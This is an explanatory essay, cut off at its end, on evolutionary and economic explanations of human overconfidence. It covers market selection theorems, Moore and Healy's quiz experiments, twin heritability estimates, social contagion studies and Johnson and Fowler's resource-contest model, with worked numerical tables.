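# Why natural selection might favour overconfidence

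## What is overconfidence, and why would natural selection be expected to remove it?

Overconfidence is the belief that one's ability, strength or chance of success is greater than it is. Researchers have reported it among judges, physicians, engineers, entrepreneurs, negotiators and managers. Much of the research is about how large the bias is and what harm it does. Evolutionary biologists and game theorists ask why people have it at all.

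*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2011) poses the best-known version of this question. It starts from the observation that overconfidence is among the most consistent and widespread biases in human psychology, yet leads people into faulty assessments and hazardous decisions. Writers have blamed it for the First World War, the Vietnam war, the war in Iraq and the financial crisis of 2008. If overconfident beliefs are both false and harmful, people who judged themselves accurately should have made better choices and left more descendants, until nearly everyone was like them. Johnson and Fowler's null hypothesis is that biases lead to worse behaviour and so die out.

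Their own model, a contest over a resource, gives a different result when the prize is large compared with the losses from fighting. But there is a serious argument for the null hypothesis, and rival explanations of overconfidence are easiest to understand as objections to particular steps of that argument.

### The forms of overconfidence, and some evolutionary terms

Psychologists use "overconfidence" for several different errors. *Overestimation* means rating one's own performance too high, as when a student expects 80 marks and gets 65. *Overplacement* means rating oneself too high relative to others, as when a student in the middle of the class believes she is in the top tenth. *Overprecision* means being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate, as when someone is 90% certain of answers that turn out right 70% of the time. A person can easily show one error and not another. On a very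 easy exam, a student who expected 90 and scored 95 has underestimated her performance, but she may still wrongly believe that she beat most of the class.

Johnson and Fowler group three tendencies under the broader label *positive illusions*. People exaggerate their own qualities, as when most drivers think they are better than average. They overestimate their control over events, as when a gambler throws the dice harder to get a high number. They also feel invulnerable to risk, as when a smoker accepts the statistics on lung cancer but thinks they don't apply to him.

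*Fitness* is expected reproductive success. If one type of bird rears three chicks in an average year and another rears two, a bird of the first type is fitter, even if a storm destroys its nest. In formal models, fitness is the payoff that determines which types spread, whether by inheritance or because others copy whoever is doing well.

Selection is *frequency-dependent* when a type's fitness depends on how common it is. The standard illustration is the Hawk–Dove game, a model of animal fighting. Hawks fight until they win or are injured, while Doves display but retreat if attacked. Suppose the prize adds 2 to fitness and an injury subtracts 4. A lone Hawk among Doves gains 2 from each contest, while the Doves share prizes with one another and average 1. In a population of Hawks, the Hawks average −1 per fight, so a lone Dove does better by retreating and getting 0. The population settles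 at half Hawks and half Doves.

A type is *evolutionarily stable* if, once it is common, a rare alternative cannot displace it. With the numbers above, neither Hawk nor Dove is stable. If the prize is worth 4 and an injury subtracts 2, Hawk is stable, because Hawks then average 1 against each other and a Dove among them still gets nothing.

These last two ideas set the standard of proof for any explanation of overconfidence. Boldness might help an individual when most others are timid but do it great harm when most others are bold, so evidence that one overconfident individual prospers does not yet explain a population full of them. An explanation has to show that the bias can spread when rare, or persist when common, against competitors who judge their own abilities accurately.

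### Why accurate beliefs ought to win

Philosophers of mind have argued that selection should favour true beliefs because beliefs guide action. A thirsty animal that believes the river is to the north will find water there only if it is right. McKay and Dennett, in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, trace this default presumption to Jerry Fodor, Ruth Millikan and Dennett's own earlier work. They add that tools are reliable only if something produces them reliably, so evolution must have built systems for forming true beliefs, and these systems must work from evidence. McKay and Dennett think a device that produced mostly true beliefs without evidence would be as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. The ideal standard for a belief-forming system is Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives.

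The presumption leaves plenty of room for error. A short-sighted eye misrepresents the world because something in it has gone wrong. A healthy eye also misrepresents a straight stick half under water, because eyes do not correct for refraction. On the orthodox view every false belief is like one of these cases, a breakdown or a tolerable limit of the design, and in neither case does the falsehood do its owner any good. (McKay and Dennett go on to argue that positive illusions are an exception.)

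There is reason to doubt that overconfidence is a harmless limit of this sort, because the error looks both damaging and correctable. Refraction is a rare problem for an animal that lives on land, but people get evidence about their own ability whenever they lose a contest or a plan fails, and a mind that learned from evidence at all should be able to use it. The fact that overconfidence is common does not settle the matter, since short sight affects 70 to 90% of people in some Asian populations.

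Economists reached a similar expectation by reasoning about profit, as Blume and Easley (2007) recount in *Market Competition and Selection*. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that the economic system selects firms by the profits they actually realise, whatever reasoning or luck produced them. Milton Friedman went further in 1953, writing that a business whose behaviour happens to match rational, informed maximisation of returns will prosper and expand, while one whose behaviour does not will lose resources. Economists may therefore treat firms as if they maximised profit, even if no manager calculates how to maximise it.

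Alchian was the more careful of the two. He compared competition to a race in which the prize goes to the fastest runner even if all the runners loaf. Selection picks the best of the types present, so if every type is biased, the winner will be too. Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that anyone who believes in profit maximisation because of natural selection ought to model the selection itself. When Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner did something like this in 1999, they found that firms which maximise the expected value of their dividends almost surely go bankrupt in the end, because they pay out so much to their owners that they eventually can't survive a run of bad luck.

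The version of the argument most relevant to belief concerns investors. If some traders forecast better than others, they should keep taking money from the others. Lawrence Blume and David Easley began to work on this claim in 1981 and named it the market selection hypothesis. Their 1992 result partly supported it. They showed that among traders who save the same share of their wealth, those who maximise the expected logarithm of next period's wealth eventually own everything. A trader with correct beliefs and logarithmic utility does this. Logarithmic utility means that equal percentage gains are worth the same, so going from 100 to 200 matters as much as going from 200 to 400. But if nobody in the market follows the logarithmic rule, the most accurate forecaster may not end up the richest.

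Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, dealt with the gap by letting traders choose how much to save. If all traders discount the future at the same rate, those who predict accurately drive out those who do not, whether or not anyone has logarithmic utility. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result more generally to competitive economies with complete markets, in which people can trade a claim on every possible outcome. In these economies, who survives depends only on traders' patience and beliefs, not on their taste for risk.

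### Two traders and a fair coin

In a simple example of the mechanism, two traders with logarithmic utility each start with 100 and bet on repeated tosses of a fair coin. One correctly believes that the probability of heads is 0.5, while the other, the optimist, believes it is 0.6. Heads represents the success of the optimist's own venture, so the optimist is overconfident.

The best plan for a trader with logarithmic utility is to "bet one's beliefs" by dividing wealth between the outcomes in proportion to the probability the trader gives each one. The accurate trader puts 50 on heads and 50 on tails, and the optimist puts 60 on heads and 40 on tails. After the toss, the two traders split the whole pool of 200 in proportion to what each staked on the winning outcome.

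| | Stake on heads | Stake on tails | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate trader | 50 | 50 | 90.9 | 111.1 |
| Optimist | 60 | 40 | 109.1 | 88.9 |

The optimist gains when the coin lands heads but loses slightly more when it lands tails. This is because the two traders together have put 110 of the 200 on heads, so the market prices heads at 0.55 when it is worth 0.50. The optimist is therefore buying the overpriced side of the bet, and the accurate trader the underpriced side.

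What matters over many tosses is the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the other trader's. Each head multiplies it by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each tail by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Prices drop out of this calculation, so the same two numbers apply however the wealth is divided at the time. One head and one tail together multiply the ratio by 0.96. In logarithms, the average change per toss is

½ log 1.2 + ½ log 0.8 ≈ −0.0204.

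If 100 of 200 tosses come up heads, the ratio falls to 0.96^100, or about 1.7%, of its starting value. With luck, the optimist can still be ahead after 200 tosses, but this takes at least 111 heads, which has a chance of about 7%. After 1,000 tosses, the chance of being ahead is below one in a thousand.

Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, give the general formula. If the true probability of an event is q and a trader bets as if it were a, the trader's error is

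q log(q/a) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − a)).

This quantity, the relative entropy, is zero when a equals q and positive otherwise. Over the long run, the logarithm of the ratio of two traders' wealth changes on average by the difference between their errors per toss. The optimist's error is 0.0204 and the accurate trader's is zero. If both were wrong, the one with the smaller error would eventually hold all the wealth, as in Alchian's race.

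Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, point out that a trader's share of the wealth changes by exactly the same rule as the probability a Bayesian observer would give that trader's belief, treated as a hypothesis about the coin. Wealth therefore moves toward the traders whose beliefs better predict the tosses, just as the observer's probabilities would, even if no trader changes his mind.

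The formula implies that small errors do little harm. For a fair coin, the loss per toss is roughly twice the square of the error in probability, so a trader who believes the probability is 0.51 loses only about 0.0002 per toss and needs some 20,000 tosses to fall as far as the optimist fell in 200. Selection may therefore be certain to remove a slight bias eventually but still be too weak to notice for a long time.

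The other qualification is that patience can make up for error. In Blume and Easley's survey, a trader's chance of survival depends on an index, the logarithm of the discount factor minus the relative entropy. The discount factor, between 0 and 1, is the weight a person puts on consumption one period later. If the accurate trader has a discount factor of 0.95, an optimist with a discount factor of 0.97 has a slightly higher index and drives the accurate trader out, despite misjudging the odds of every toss.

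When traders have equal discount factors, though, even a small disadvantage can ruin a trader in these models. Easley and colleagues compared Bayesian traders, who start from a list of hypotheses and revise the probability of each, with traders who use "no-regret" methods. These methods adjust a portfolio in response to results, without a list of hypotheses, and guarantee that the total shortfall against the best fixed portfolio grows only slowly. A no-regret trader of this sort still eventually loses everything to a Bayesian whose list includes the truth. But if every hypothesis on the list is even slightly wrong, the Bayesian loses everything instead.

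Overconfident traders can still look successful. In 1990 and 1991, Bradford De Long and colleagues argued that traders with wrong beliefs may earn higher expected returns because they take more risk, and that overconfident traders could come to dominate a market. Blume and Easley reply that expected return is the wrong measure of survival, and that the result about market dominance takes prices as given, so the traders are not really trading with one another.

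A coin toss illustrates their point about returns. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and money bet on the correct side doubles. A trader who knows this bets 60 on heads and 40 on tails, and has 104 on average after one toss. An overconfident trader who believes the probability of heads is 0.8 bets 80 and 20, and has 112 on average. But if each trader keeps splitting their money this way for 50 tosses and gets the expected 30 heads, the first ends with about 274 and the overconfident one with about 1.5. The overconfident trader's higher average comes from rare sequences with unusually many heads.

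This last penalty applies only partly to biology. A trader's wealth compounds through a single sequence of bets, whereas many bodies carry the same gene at once. If their luck is independent, the gene's spread in each generation depends on the simple average of their reproductive success, and the ruin of one bearer does not end the line. A gene is in the trader's position only when the same event, such as a drought or war, affects all its bearers at once.

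The analogy between markets and natural selection can be exact. Norman has found conditions, including logarithmic utility, under which shares of consumption follow the replicator dynamics, the standard equation of evolutionary game theory in which a type grows if it earns more than the population average. Blume and Easley are warier about their own models, which they describe as distinctly not biological, and they find nothing in them that corresponds to genetic transmission.

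### What the argument assumes

The coin example works because its setting is simple, and the result depends heavily on each of the following conditions. The traders can bet on every outcome, and their beliefs do not affect how the coin falls. Nobody changes his behaviour because he has noticed that his rival is an optimist, and neither trader has any defect apart from the one false belief.

Economists have studied the first one, complete markets, most closely. When some bets are unavailable, an accurate trader may have no way to profit from another's mistake. Blume and Easley's survey contains a deliberately contrived example. Two equally patient traders can buy only one asset, which doubles the money put into it. One knows this, and the other expects it to triple. Under the assumed preferences, expecting a higher return makes a person save more, so the optimist saves three-eighths of his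 wealth each period and the accurate trader saves a quarter. Both earn the same return, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate trader's grows by half each period. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader holds under 2% of their joint wealth after ten periods.

If there were a separate financial claim that paid only when the return was high, the accurate trader could profit by selling it to the optimist. Without such a claim, the optimist's mistake just makes him save more, as a thrifty person would. Given the true return, the accurate trader is right to consume more now, and he has the better life by his own standards. But selection favours the trader who accumulates more wealth, even though saving that much can leave him worse off.

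Later work shows that the example is not isolated, and that the effects of incomplete markets vary. Beker and Chattopadhyay (2009), in *Consumption Dynamics in General Equilibrium*, studied economies with two people and one short-lived asset. They constructed a case in which someone with correct beliefs, and slightly more patience than the other person, ends up consuming nothing. But they also proved that in most economies where incomes move among a fixed set of levels by a stable random process, a person whose income never falls to zero cannot end up consuming nothing, even with beliefs that would be ruinous in complete markets. Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov (2013), in *Wealth Dynamics in a Bond Economy with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, studied an economy where people can trade only a risk-free bond. Both people survive there, but the one who is still learning how the economy behaves accumulates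 wealth, while the one who already knows ends up at his debt limit.

Findings differ on whether traders with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs are favoured even in incomplete markets. Blume and Easley's 2007 survey reports Sandroni's observation that they are, but in Beker and Chattopadhyay's leading example such a trader vanishes. That trader has income only at the start, while the other receives income forever, so the advantage may depend on the pattern of income.

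Even with complete markets, selection does not remove false beliefs in every model. Blume and Easley note that if total income keeps growing or shrinking fast enough, the shape of people's utility functions also affects who survives. Borovicka finds that people with different beliefs can coexist in the long run under "recursive" preferences, a more flexible family that separates attitudes to risk from attitudes to timing. The claim that selection removes false beliefs is thus a theorem about a particular class of economies, which makes it a reasonable starting point but weaker support for a general law than Friedman supposed.

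The remaining assumptions probably matter more for overconfidence. People compete against opponents who watch them, at tasks where effort affects the result, far more often than they bet on coin tosses.

First, overconfidence can help its owner by changing how opponents behave. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) distinguishes two effects of a bias on its owner. The direct effect comes through the owner's own actions. It is negligible for a small bias, because a slight departure from the best choice does almost no harm. (In the coin example, a tenth of the error did about a hundredth of the damage.) The indirect effect comes through how other people respond, and it need not be negligible. If rivals give ground to someone they know to be overconfident, a little overconfidence can bring a real gain while doing its owner almost no direct harm. The market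 models exclude this possibility because every trader in them takes prices as given and nobody responds to any particular trader.

The assumption about effort can fail just as easily. Suppose the optimist works harder because he believes his venture has a 0.6 chance of success, and this raises the true chance above 0.5. Against a rival who keeps betting at 0.5, he breaks even when the true chance reaches about 0.55 and gets richer above that. He can therefore profit even if his belief is still too high, because it only has to be nearer the truth than his rival's.

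Finally, optimism might offset some other defect in the optimist. Gannon and Zhang (2020), in *An Evolutionary Justification for Overconfidence*, review several models of this kind, including an earlier one by Zhang in which the best belief for a risk-averse decision maker is too optimistic. For example, a forager might have to choose between 4 units of food for certain and an even chance of 9 units or none. The gamble yields more on average, 4.5 units. But if the forager values food by its square root, the certain meal is worth 2 to him and the gamble only 1.5, so he refuses the gamble. If he believes that he succeeds 70% of the time, the gamble seems worth 2.1 and he accepts it. He then eats more on average than an equally cautious forager who knows the odds.

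One objection is that selection should have removed the excessive caution and left the belief alone. In an answer that Gannon and Zhang mention, Jeffrey Ely compares evolution to a software company that keeps issuing patches and never rewrites the program. He may be right, but this type of explanation then depends on a flaw that should be supported by separate evidence.

The benefits that Johnson and Fowler list for overconfidence can be grouped by the assumption that must be false for each to arise. Ambition helps people who would otherwise pass up contests worth entering, so there must be some other flaw, such as the forager's caution, for overconfidence to correct. Morale and persistence help only if belief changes effort. Resolve also works through effort, and it may also influence an opponent, who has reason to give way to someone plainly prepared to go on. Credible bluffing works only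 by influencing opponents. Johnson and Fowler's own model drops the assumption of a complete market. Anyone who claims a resource unopposed gets it for free, and a stronger rival who misjudges the claimant may never turn up, so overconfidence can help without bluffing or extra effort.

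## Are people really overconfident, and is the trait inherited?

In 1981 the psychologist Ola Svenson asked Swedish and American drivers to place their own driving in one of ten bands, from the worst tenth of their group to the best. He acknowledged in the instructions that this was difficult because nobody knew everyone in the room (quoted in Benoît and Dubra, *Overconfidence?*, 2007). Among the Swedes, 77% thought they were safer than the median driver and 69% thought they were more skilful. Among the Americans, 82.5% put their skill in the top 30%. Other researchers have reported that most people think they are more intelligent than their average peer, and that most managers rate their own performance above average.

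On easy tasks, more people place themselves in the top half of a group than can belong there, but a survey like Svenson's does not show that any of them has made a mistake. On hard tasks, the pattern reverses. An evolutionary explanation of overplacement is needed only if people actually have this bias.

### Hard tasks and easy tasks

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, measured overestimation, overplacement and overprecision in the same people. They gave 82 students 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, split equally between easy, medium and hard. Before and just after each quiz, the students estimated how likely each possible score was for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They earned more for ranking high on the quiz and for forecasting accurately, so they had a reason to be honest.

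| Quiz | Average score | Score students thought they had | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

The last column is the lead students believed they had over the other person minus their actual lead. On easy quizzes, they slightly underestimated their own scores but overrated themselves relative to others. On hard quizzes, they overestimated their own scores but believed others had done even better. Averaged over all the quizzes, they rated themselves slightly too low relative to others.

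Moore and Healy explain this without assuming that people want to feel superior. People know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they fall back on what they expected beforehand, especially when judging others. Suppose a student expects everyone to score about 5 on a quiz, but it is so easy that everyone scores 9. She thinks she got 9, but allows for lucky guesses and trick questions and settles on 8. Because the quiz seemed easy, she also raises her estimate for the others, but only to 7. She has underestimated her own score by one point and wrongly believes that she beat the others by one. If everyone scored 1 instead, she would estimate 2 for herself and 3 for the others by the same reasoning.

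The explanation fits a good deal of older evidence. People rate themselves below the median at juggling and riding a unicycle. In one study, students gave themselves on average a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. New drivers think they are worse than average, and experienced drivers think they are better. Smokers tend to overestimate their own chance of lung cancer, even while believing that they are at less risk than other smokers.

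If Moore and Healy are right, experience may not correct these errors. The students in their study received full results after every quiz, yet their estimates were no better at the end than at the start. They did not know how hard each new quiz would be, so it was sensible to rely partly on prior expectations.

Overprecision, by contrast, appeared at every level of difficulty, and Moore and Healy's theory does not explain it. The ranges of scores that students were about 90% sure of contained the true score only 73% of the time. The gap was largest before the quiz, when the ranges contained the true score 55% of the time.

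### Can most people rationally think they are above average?

Even people's overplacement on easy tasks may not be an error. Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, argue that perfectly rational people would produce the same survey results because they are unsure of their own ability.

Their 2007 paper gives an example with three equally common kinds of driver. In a given period, low-skilled drivers have an accident with probability 4/5, medium-skilled drivers have one with probability 2/5, and high-skilled drivers never have one. At first, no driver knows which kind he is. The expected results for fifteen drivers are as follows.

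| Skill | Drivers | Have an accident | Have no accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Medium | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| High | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Nine of the fifteen drivers have no accident. All nine have the same evidence about themselves, and five are high-skilled, so each can correctly conclude he has a 5/9 chance of being in the top third. If a psychologist asks all fifteen to rank themselves, these nine, 60% of the population, will reasonably answer "above average". They haven't overlooked anything, and the six who had accidents correctly think poorly of their own driving.

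This reasoning has a limit. Suppose a share *x* of the population believe they have at least a probability *q* of being in the top share *y*. If their beliefs are rational, at least *qx* of the population should be in that top group, so *qx* cannot be larger than *y*. If "I am in the top half" means "I think it at least as likely as not", the Swedish figure for safety gives 0.5 × 0.77, or about 0.39, which is below 0.5. Svenson's Swedes may therefore all have been rational. The American figure, which is for the top 30%, gives 0.5 × 0.825, or about 0.41, which is above 0.30. The Americans do look overconfident, if they meant their answers in this sense.

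People who rate themselves above average may not be overconfident. Someone who gives himself a 45% chance of an IQ of 80, a 45% chance of 110 and a 10% chance of 115 is probably above the average of 100, yet his expected IQ is 97. He could honestly place himself on either side of the average. A better test would ask people how likely they think each possible score is.

Merkle and Weber (2011), in *True Overconfidence*, did this by asking participants for their complete beliefs about where they stood in the population. If people are rational, these beliefs should average out to the real distribution. In the driver example, the nine drivers without accidents each give themselves a 5/9 chance of being in the top third and the other six give themselves no chance, which averages to exactly one third. The participants rated themselves considerably higher than this rule permits, and Merkle and Weber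 concluded that the cause was a psychological bias.

Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) then ran their own experiments in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* and also found overplacement. In the first, 129 people chose between two ways of winning $10 before taking an easy test of logic and mathematics. They could bet on scoring in the top 30%, or draw a poker chip with a 50% chance of winning. About 52% bet on their own score, which is within the rational limit of 60%, so the choices alone did not show overplacement. But if these people were rational, at least half of them should have finished in the top 30%, and only 33% did. Rational people would do that badly less than 1% of the time.

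In the second experiment, 74 students stated their probability of finishing in the top half, under a payment rule that rewarded honest answers. The average should have been about 50%, but it was 67%. Nearly all the error came from students of middling ability. Those who got all five practice questions right gave themselves a 71% chance, and 71% of them did finish in the top half. Those who got three or four right gave themselves nearly the same chance, but only about 40% of them succeeded.

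These experiments used easy quizzes, where overplacement is most likely. Benoît and colleagues also cite two earlier studies, including Moore and Healy's, that met their standard and found no overplacement. People may also bet on themselves because they like being in control of the outcome. In the second experiment, a student who overstated her chance by 30 percentage points lost less than 54 cents on average, so even a mild preference for betting on herself could explain the overstatement.

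A later experiment suggests that this motive is strong. According to *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters Controlling for Control*, participants under the same kind of payment rule reported beliefs about themselves that were 18% higher than their true beliefs. Motives other than money accounted for at least 68% of what would normally count as overconfidence. People can enjoy relying on themselves and still judge their chances correctly, so if this result holds elsewhere, false belief makes up less than a third of measured overconfidence. Overplacement on easy tasks is therefore probably real, but much smaller than Svenson's percentages suggest.

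### What twins show about inheritance

Natural selection can change a trait only if people differ in it and pass on some of the difference to their children. Twin studies estimate how much of the difference is genetic. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, and twins of either kind usually grow up together. If identical twins resemble each other more closely than fraternal twins do, genes are the likely reason.

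*Heritability* is the share of the variation that comes from genetic differences. In the simplest version of the method, it is twice the gap between the two correlations. For example, if overconfidence had a correlation of 0.25 between identical twins and 0.15 between fraternal twins, its heritability would be 20%. The environment that twins share would account for another 5%, and the remaining 75% would come from experiences that only one twin had and from measurement error.

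Cesarini, Johannesson and colleagues (2009), in *Heritability of Overconfidence*, applied the twin method to 460 pairs. The twins took a 20-minute intelligence test, and the researchers measured overconfidence as the difference between the rank each twin thought they had and their actual rank. They estimated that genes explained 16–34% of the variation in overconfidence, depending on how it was defined, and that the twins' shared environment explained 5–11%. They were confident that the two together mattered, but less sure how much each contributed.

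A newer study's estimates are near the bottom of that range. *Heritability of different measures of overconfidence* (Dooley, Kettlewell and Tymula, 2025) studied 1,120 twins and estimated heritability at about 19% for overestimation and 17% for overplacement. Most of the variation came from each person's individual environment.

A heritability of 17% is low, but it is enough for selection to change the trait. In the standard formula from animal breeding, the change in one generation is the heritability multiplied by the difference between the parents' average and the population's average. If the people who became parents overplaced themselves by 10 percentile points more than average, their children would overplace themselves by about 1.7 points more than the previous generation's average. This assumes that the genetic effects add together and that the environment stays the same. Over a hundred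 generations, even much weaker selection could have a large effect.

The twin results are weaker evidence about self-belief than they appear, because overconfidence was measured as believed rank minus real rank, which depends on ability as well as belief. In the second experiment by Benoît and colleagues, students of different ability made almost the same forecast, so the less able students were more overconfident because they scored lower. If twins behave like this, genes that lower test scores will look like genes for overconfidence.

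Heritability also concerns only the differences between people. It cannot explain why people on average overrate themselves, if they do, or show that selection ever favoured overconfidence. The number of fingers, for example, has low heritability even though genes give almost everyone ten, because most of the variation comes from accidents.

For other animals, researchers have no self-rankings to compare with performance. They would have to infer an animal's opinion of its own strength from the fights it picks, but an animal that picks too many fights might have judged its strength correctly and simply be aggressive.

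### Differences between cultures and between the sexes

If individual experience matters as much as the twin studies suggest, groups with different customs should differ in confidence. In *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence*, Cheng, Anderson and colleagues (2020) review research in which people in some societies tend to overrate themselves, while people in others tend to judge themselves accurately or even underrate themselves. They contrast the !Kung hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari, who play down the size of their kills and the value of their gifts, with the energy company Enron, whose staff a former employee described as arrogantly convinced that they were smarter than everybody else. Neither example is good evidence of what people privately believe, since a hunter may call his antelope small out of politeness while knowing exactly how big it is.

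More telling evidence comes from a study, cited by Cheng and colleagues, that compared bank and trading staff with students preparing for the same careers. Both groups overrated their knowledge of finance, but the staff did so more. Because the students had also chosen finance, the difference is unlikely to arise only because overconfident people choose the industry, although the most confident students may also be the most likely to get hired.

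Men seem to be somewhat more overconfident than women. In five of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, men overplaced themselves by 3 to 9 percentile points more than women on the main task, and the gap was statistically significant in three of the five. According to Collins's *Overconfidence*, the economists Brad Barber and Terrance Odean argued in 2001 that men are more overconfident in all three senses of the word, and predicted that male investors would therefore trade more. Either selection or upbringing could have produced a gap of this size, and these measurements can't show which did.

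### Catching overconfidence from other people

Those experiments mainly tested whether people pick up overconfidence from one another. In the first, 104 students judged strangers' personalities from photographs and estimated how their accuracy ranked. They then worked in random pairs for 15 minutes and again estimated the rank of their original, solo judgments. Partners' levels of overplacement were unrelated before they worked together (a correlation of −0.12), but had a correlation of 0.32 afterwards.

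People who work together also share other experiences, so the second experiment controlled what participants saw. Cheng and colleagues asked 425 participants to guess people's weight from photographs and to rank their own accuracy, with a prize draw for those whose guesses and rankings were both accurate. Some participants first saw two answers from an invented partner whose actual rank was at about the 25th percentile. In one version the partner claimed to be at about the 90th percentile, and in the other at about the 27th. Participants who saw the boastful partner overplaced themselves by 15 percentile points, while those who saw the realistic one underplaced themselves by 11. Participants in a control group with no partner were close to accurate, underplacing themselves by 2.

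People imitated the boastful partner even though they could see the boast was false. In another experiment with 248 people, participants with a confident partner ranked themselves higher relative to others, and the increase was about the same whether the partner was skilled or unskilled. Participants also said the overconfident partner had influenced them the least.

The effect also spread indirectly. In the next experiment, 255 new participants saw real answers from the second experiment. Those whose partner had earlier seen the boastful answers overplaced themselves by about 9 points, while those whose partner had seen the realistic answers were accurate on average. In another experiment, half of the participants returned about three days later, and the difference between the two groups was still 13 points. On an unrelated word puzzle, the difference was 9 points, though both groups underplaced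 themselves.

People may just have been drawn toward whatever number they had recently seen. In the weight-guessing task, participants' self-rankings had almost no relation to their real performance, so they had little else to go on. But the last experiment is evidence against this being the whole explanation. Students at the University of Illinois saw the same kinds of answers, attributed either to a fellow student or to someone at Ohio State, their main football rival. Seeing a boastful fellow student's answers raised their overplacement by about 20 points compared with seeing a realistic one's, but a boastful rival's answers had no clear effect.

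Overconfidence can therefore spread without any genetic change. In the evolutionary models where types spread by imitation, people copy whoever is doing well, but these participants copied confident partners who were doing badly. A habit that spreads this way could become common even if it harmed everyone who had it.

Copying also works in both directions. Since real ranks average about 50, the control group in the second experiment must have placed itself near the 48th percentile. From that baseline, participants with a partner moved roughly two-fifths of the way toward the partner's claim, whether it was the boastful partner's or the realistic partner's lower one. Such imitation makes group members more alike, but it raises average confidence only if confident people are watched more often, which might happen if confidence gives them status.

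### The form of overconfidence in the evolutionary models

The evolutionary models are mainly about overplacement relative to a particular rival. In Johnson and Fowler's model, an individual decides whether to claim a resource by comparing its own strength with its opponent's. If it overestimates its own strength but judges its opponent's correctly on average, it also overplaces itself.

People can overestimate themselves and still underrate themselves relative to others. On the hard quizzes, Moore and Healy's students overestimated their own scores by 0.79 points, but overestimated the other person's by about 2.15. Someone who judged a fight the same way would overestimate his own strength and still back down from opponents he could beat. A model in which overconfidence makes people bolder therefore fits the easy quizzes better than the hard ones.

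These models leave out overprecision, which is being too sure of one's judgment. It makes people attack too readily when they think they are stronger and give up too readily when they think they are weaker. An advantage in claiming resources would not explain why people make both mistakes, yet overprecision is the one of the three forms that Moore and Healy found on both easy and hard quizzes.

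## How can overconfidence win contested resources?

In Johnson and Fowler's model, confidence affects only whether a contestant claims a prize that somebody else may also want. Overconfidence can still spread, because contestants who are unsure of each other's strength sometimes give up a prize they could have had.

### The contest

Two individuals come across a resource that would add *r* to the fitness of whoever gets it, and each decides whether to claim it. If only one does, it gets the resource without a fight. If both do, they fight, which lowers each one's fitness by *c*, and the stronger one takes the resource. If neither claims it, neither gets it.

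Each individual claims the resource if it thinks it would win a fight. It compares its own strength with its rival's, and it can be wrong about both. Its estimate of its own strength is its true strength plus a fixed amount *k*, which is positive for an overconfident individual, zero for an unbiased one and negative for an underconfident one. Its estimate of the rival's strength contains a perception error, which in the simplest version of the model always has the same size, *e*, and is equally likely to make the rival look stronger or weaker than it is.

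Suppose *e* is 1 and an individual has a strength of 5. A rival with a strength of 4.6 will look like either 5.6 or 3.6. An unbiased individual gives way when the rival looks like 5.6, although it would have won. An individual that is overconfident by 1 thinks its strength is 6 and claims in both cases, so the bias helps. But a rival with a strength of 6.5 will look like either 7.5 or 5.5. An unbiased individual never claims against this rival, while the overconfident one does so half the time. It then always loses, because a rival that much stronger will certainly claim too.

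An individual's expected fitness from a contest is

E(f) = pW(r − c) − pL c + pO r,

where pW is the probability that it fights and wins, pL the probability that it fights and loses, and pO the probability that it claims unopposed. Otherwise it gets nothing. Real strength decides every fight, so *k* can change fitness only by changing how often each of these outcomes occurs.

### An overconfident newcomer

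Suppose the prize is worth 2, fighting reduces a contestant's payoff by 1, and the perception error is 1. The difference in strength between two randomly chosen individuals follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Everyone is unbiased except one newcomer, who is overconfident by 1. The table compares the newcomer's average payoff with that of an unbiased individual.

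| Real lead over the rival | Share of contests | Unbiased individual's payoff | Overconfident newcomer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 | 16% | 2 | 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 34% | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| −1 to 0 | 34% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −2 to −1 | 14% | 0 | −0.5 |
| Below −2 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| All contests | 100% | 0.66 | 0.85 |

The newcomer gains when it is slightly stronger than its rival. An unbiased individual in that position claims only half the time, because the rival looks too strong the other half of the time, but the newcomer always claims. The rival also claims half the time, so the newcomer averages 2 minus half the damage from a fight, or 1.5. Its bias hurts it only against rivals who are stronger by between 1 and 2, and these are less common.

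In terms of the formula, an unbiased individual wins a fight in 8.5% of contests, loses one in another 8.5%, and takes the prize unopposed in 33%. The newcomer wins a fight in 17% of contests, loses one in 15%, and takes the prize unopposed in 41%. Its bias leads it into nearly twice as many fights, but it comes out ahead because it also takes more prizes unopposed.

Some of these free prizes come from stronger rivals who overrate the claimant and stay away. This is the most surprising way to gain in the model, since a weak individual can get something it could never win by fighting. In the table, though, the unbiased individual does this just as well as the newcomer. When a rival is stronger by less than 1, the unbiased individual and the newcomer each claim half the time, and the rival leaves half of those claims uncontested.

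Bias also has some of this advantage when errors are more realistic. Suppose perception errors also follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so that small misjudgements are common and large ones rare. If an unbiased individual becomes slightly overconfident, about a quarter of the extra prizes it gets come from stronger rivals who stay away. The other three-quarters come from weaker rivals it would otherwise have yielded to. So in these examples, overconfidence helps mainly by making up for overrating one's opponents.

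### When everyone is overconfident

The newcomer's success changes as its descendants increasingly meet one another. The next table gives the average payoff to the type on the left when it meets the type at the top.

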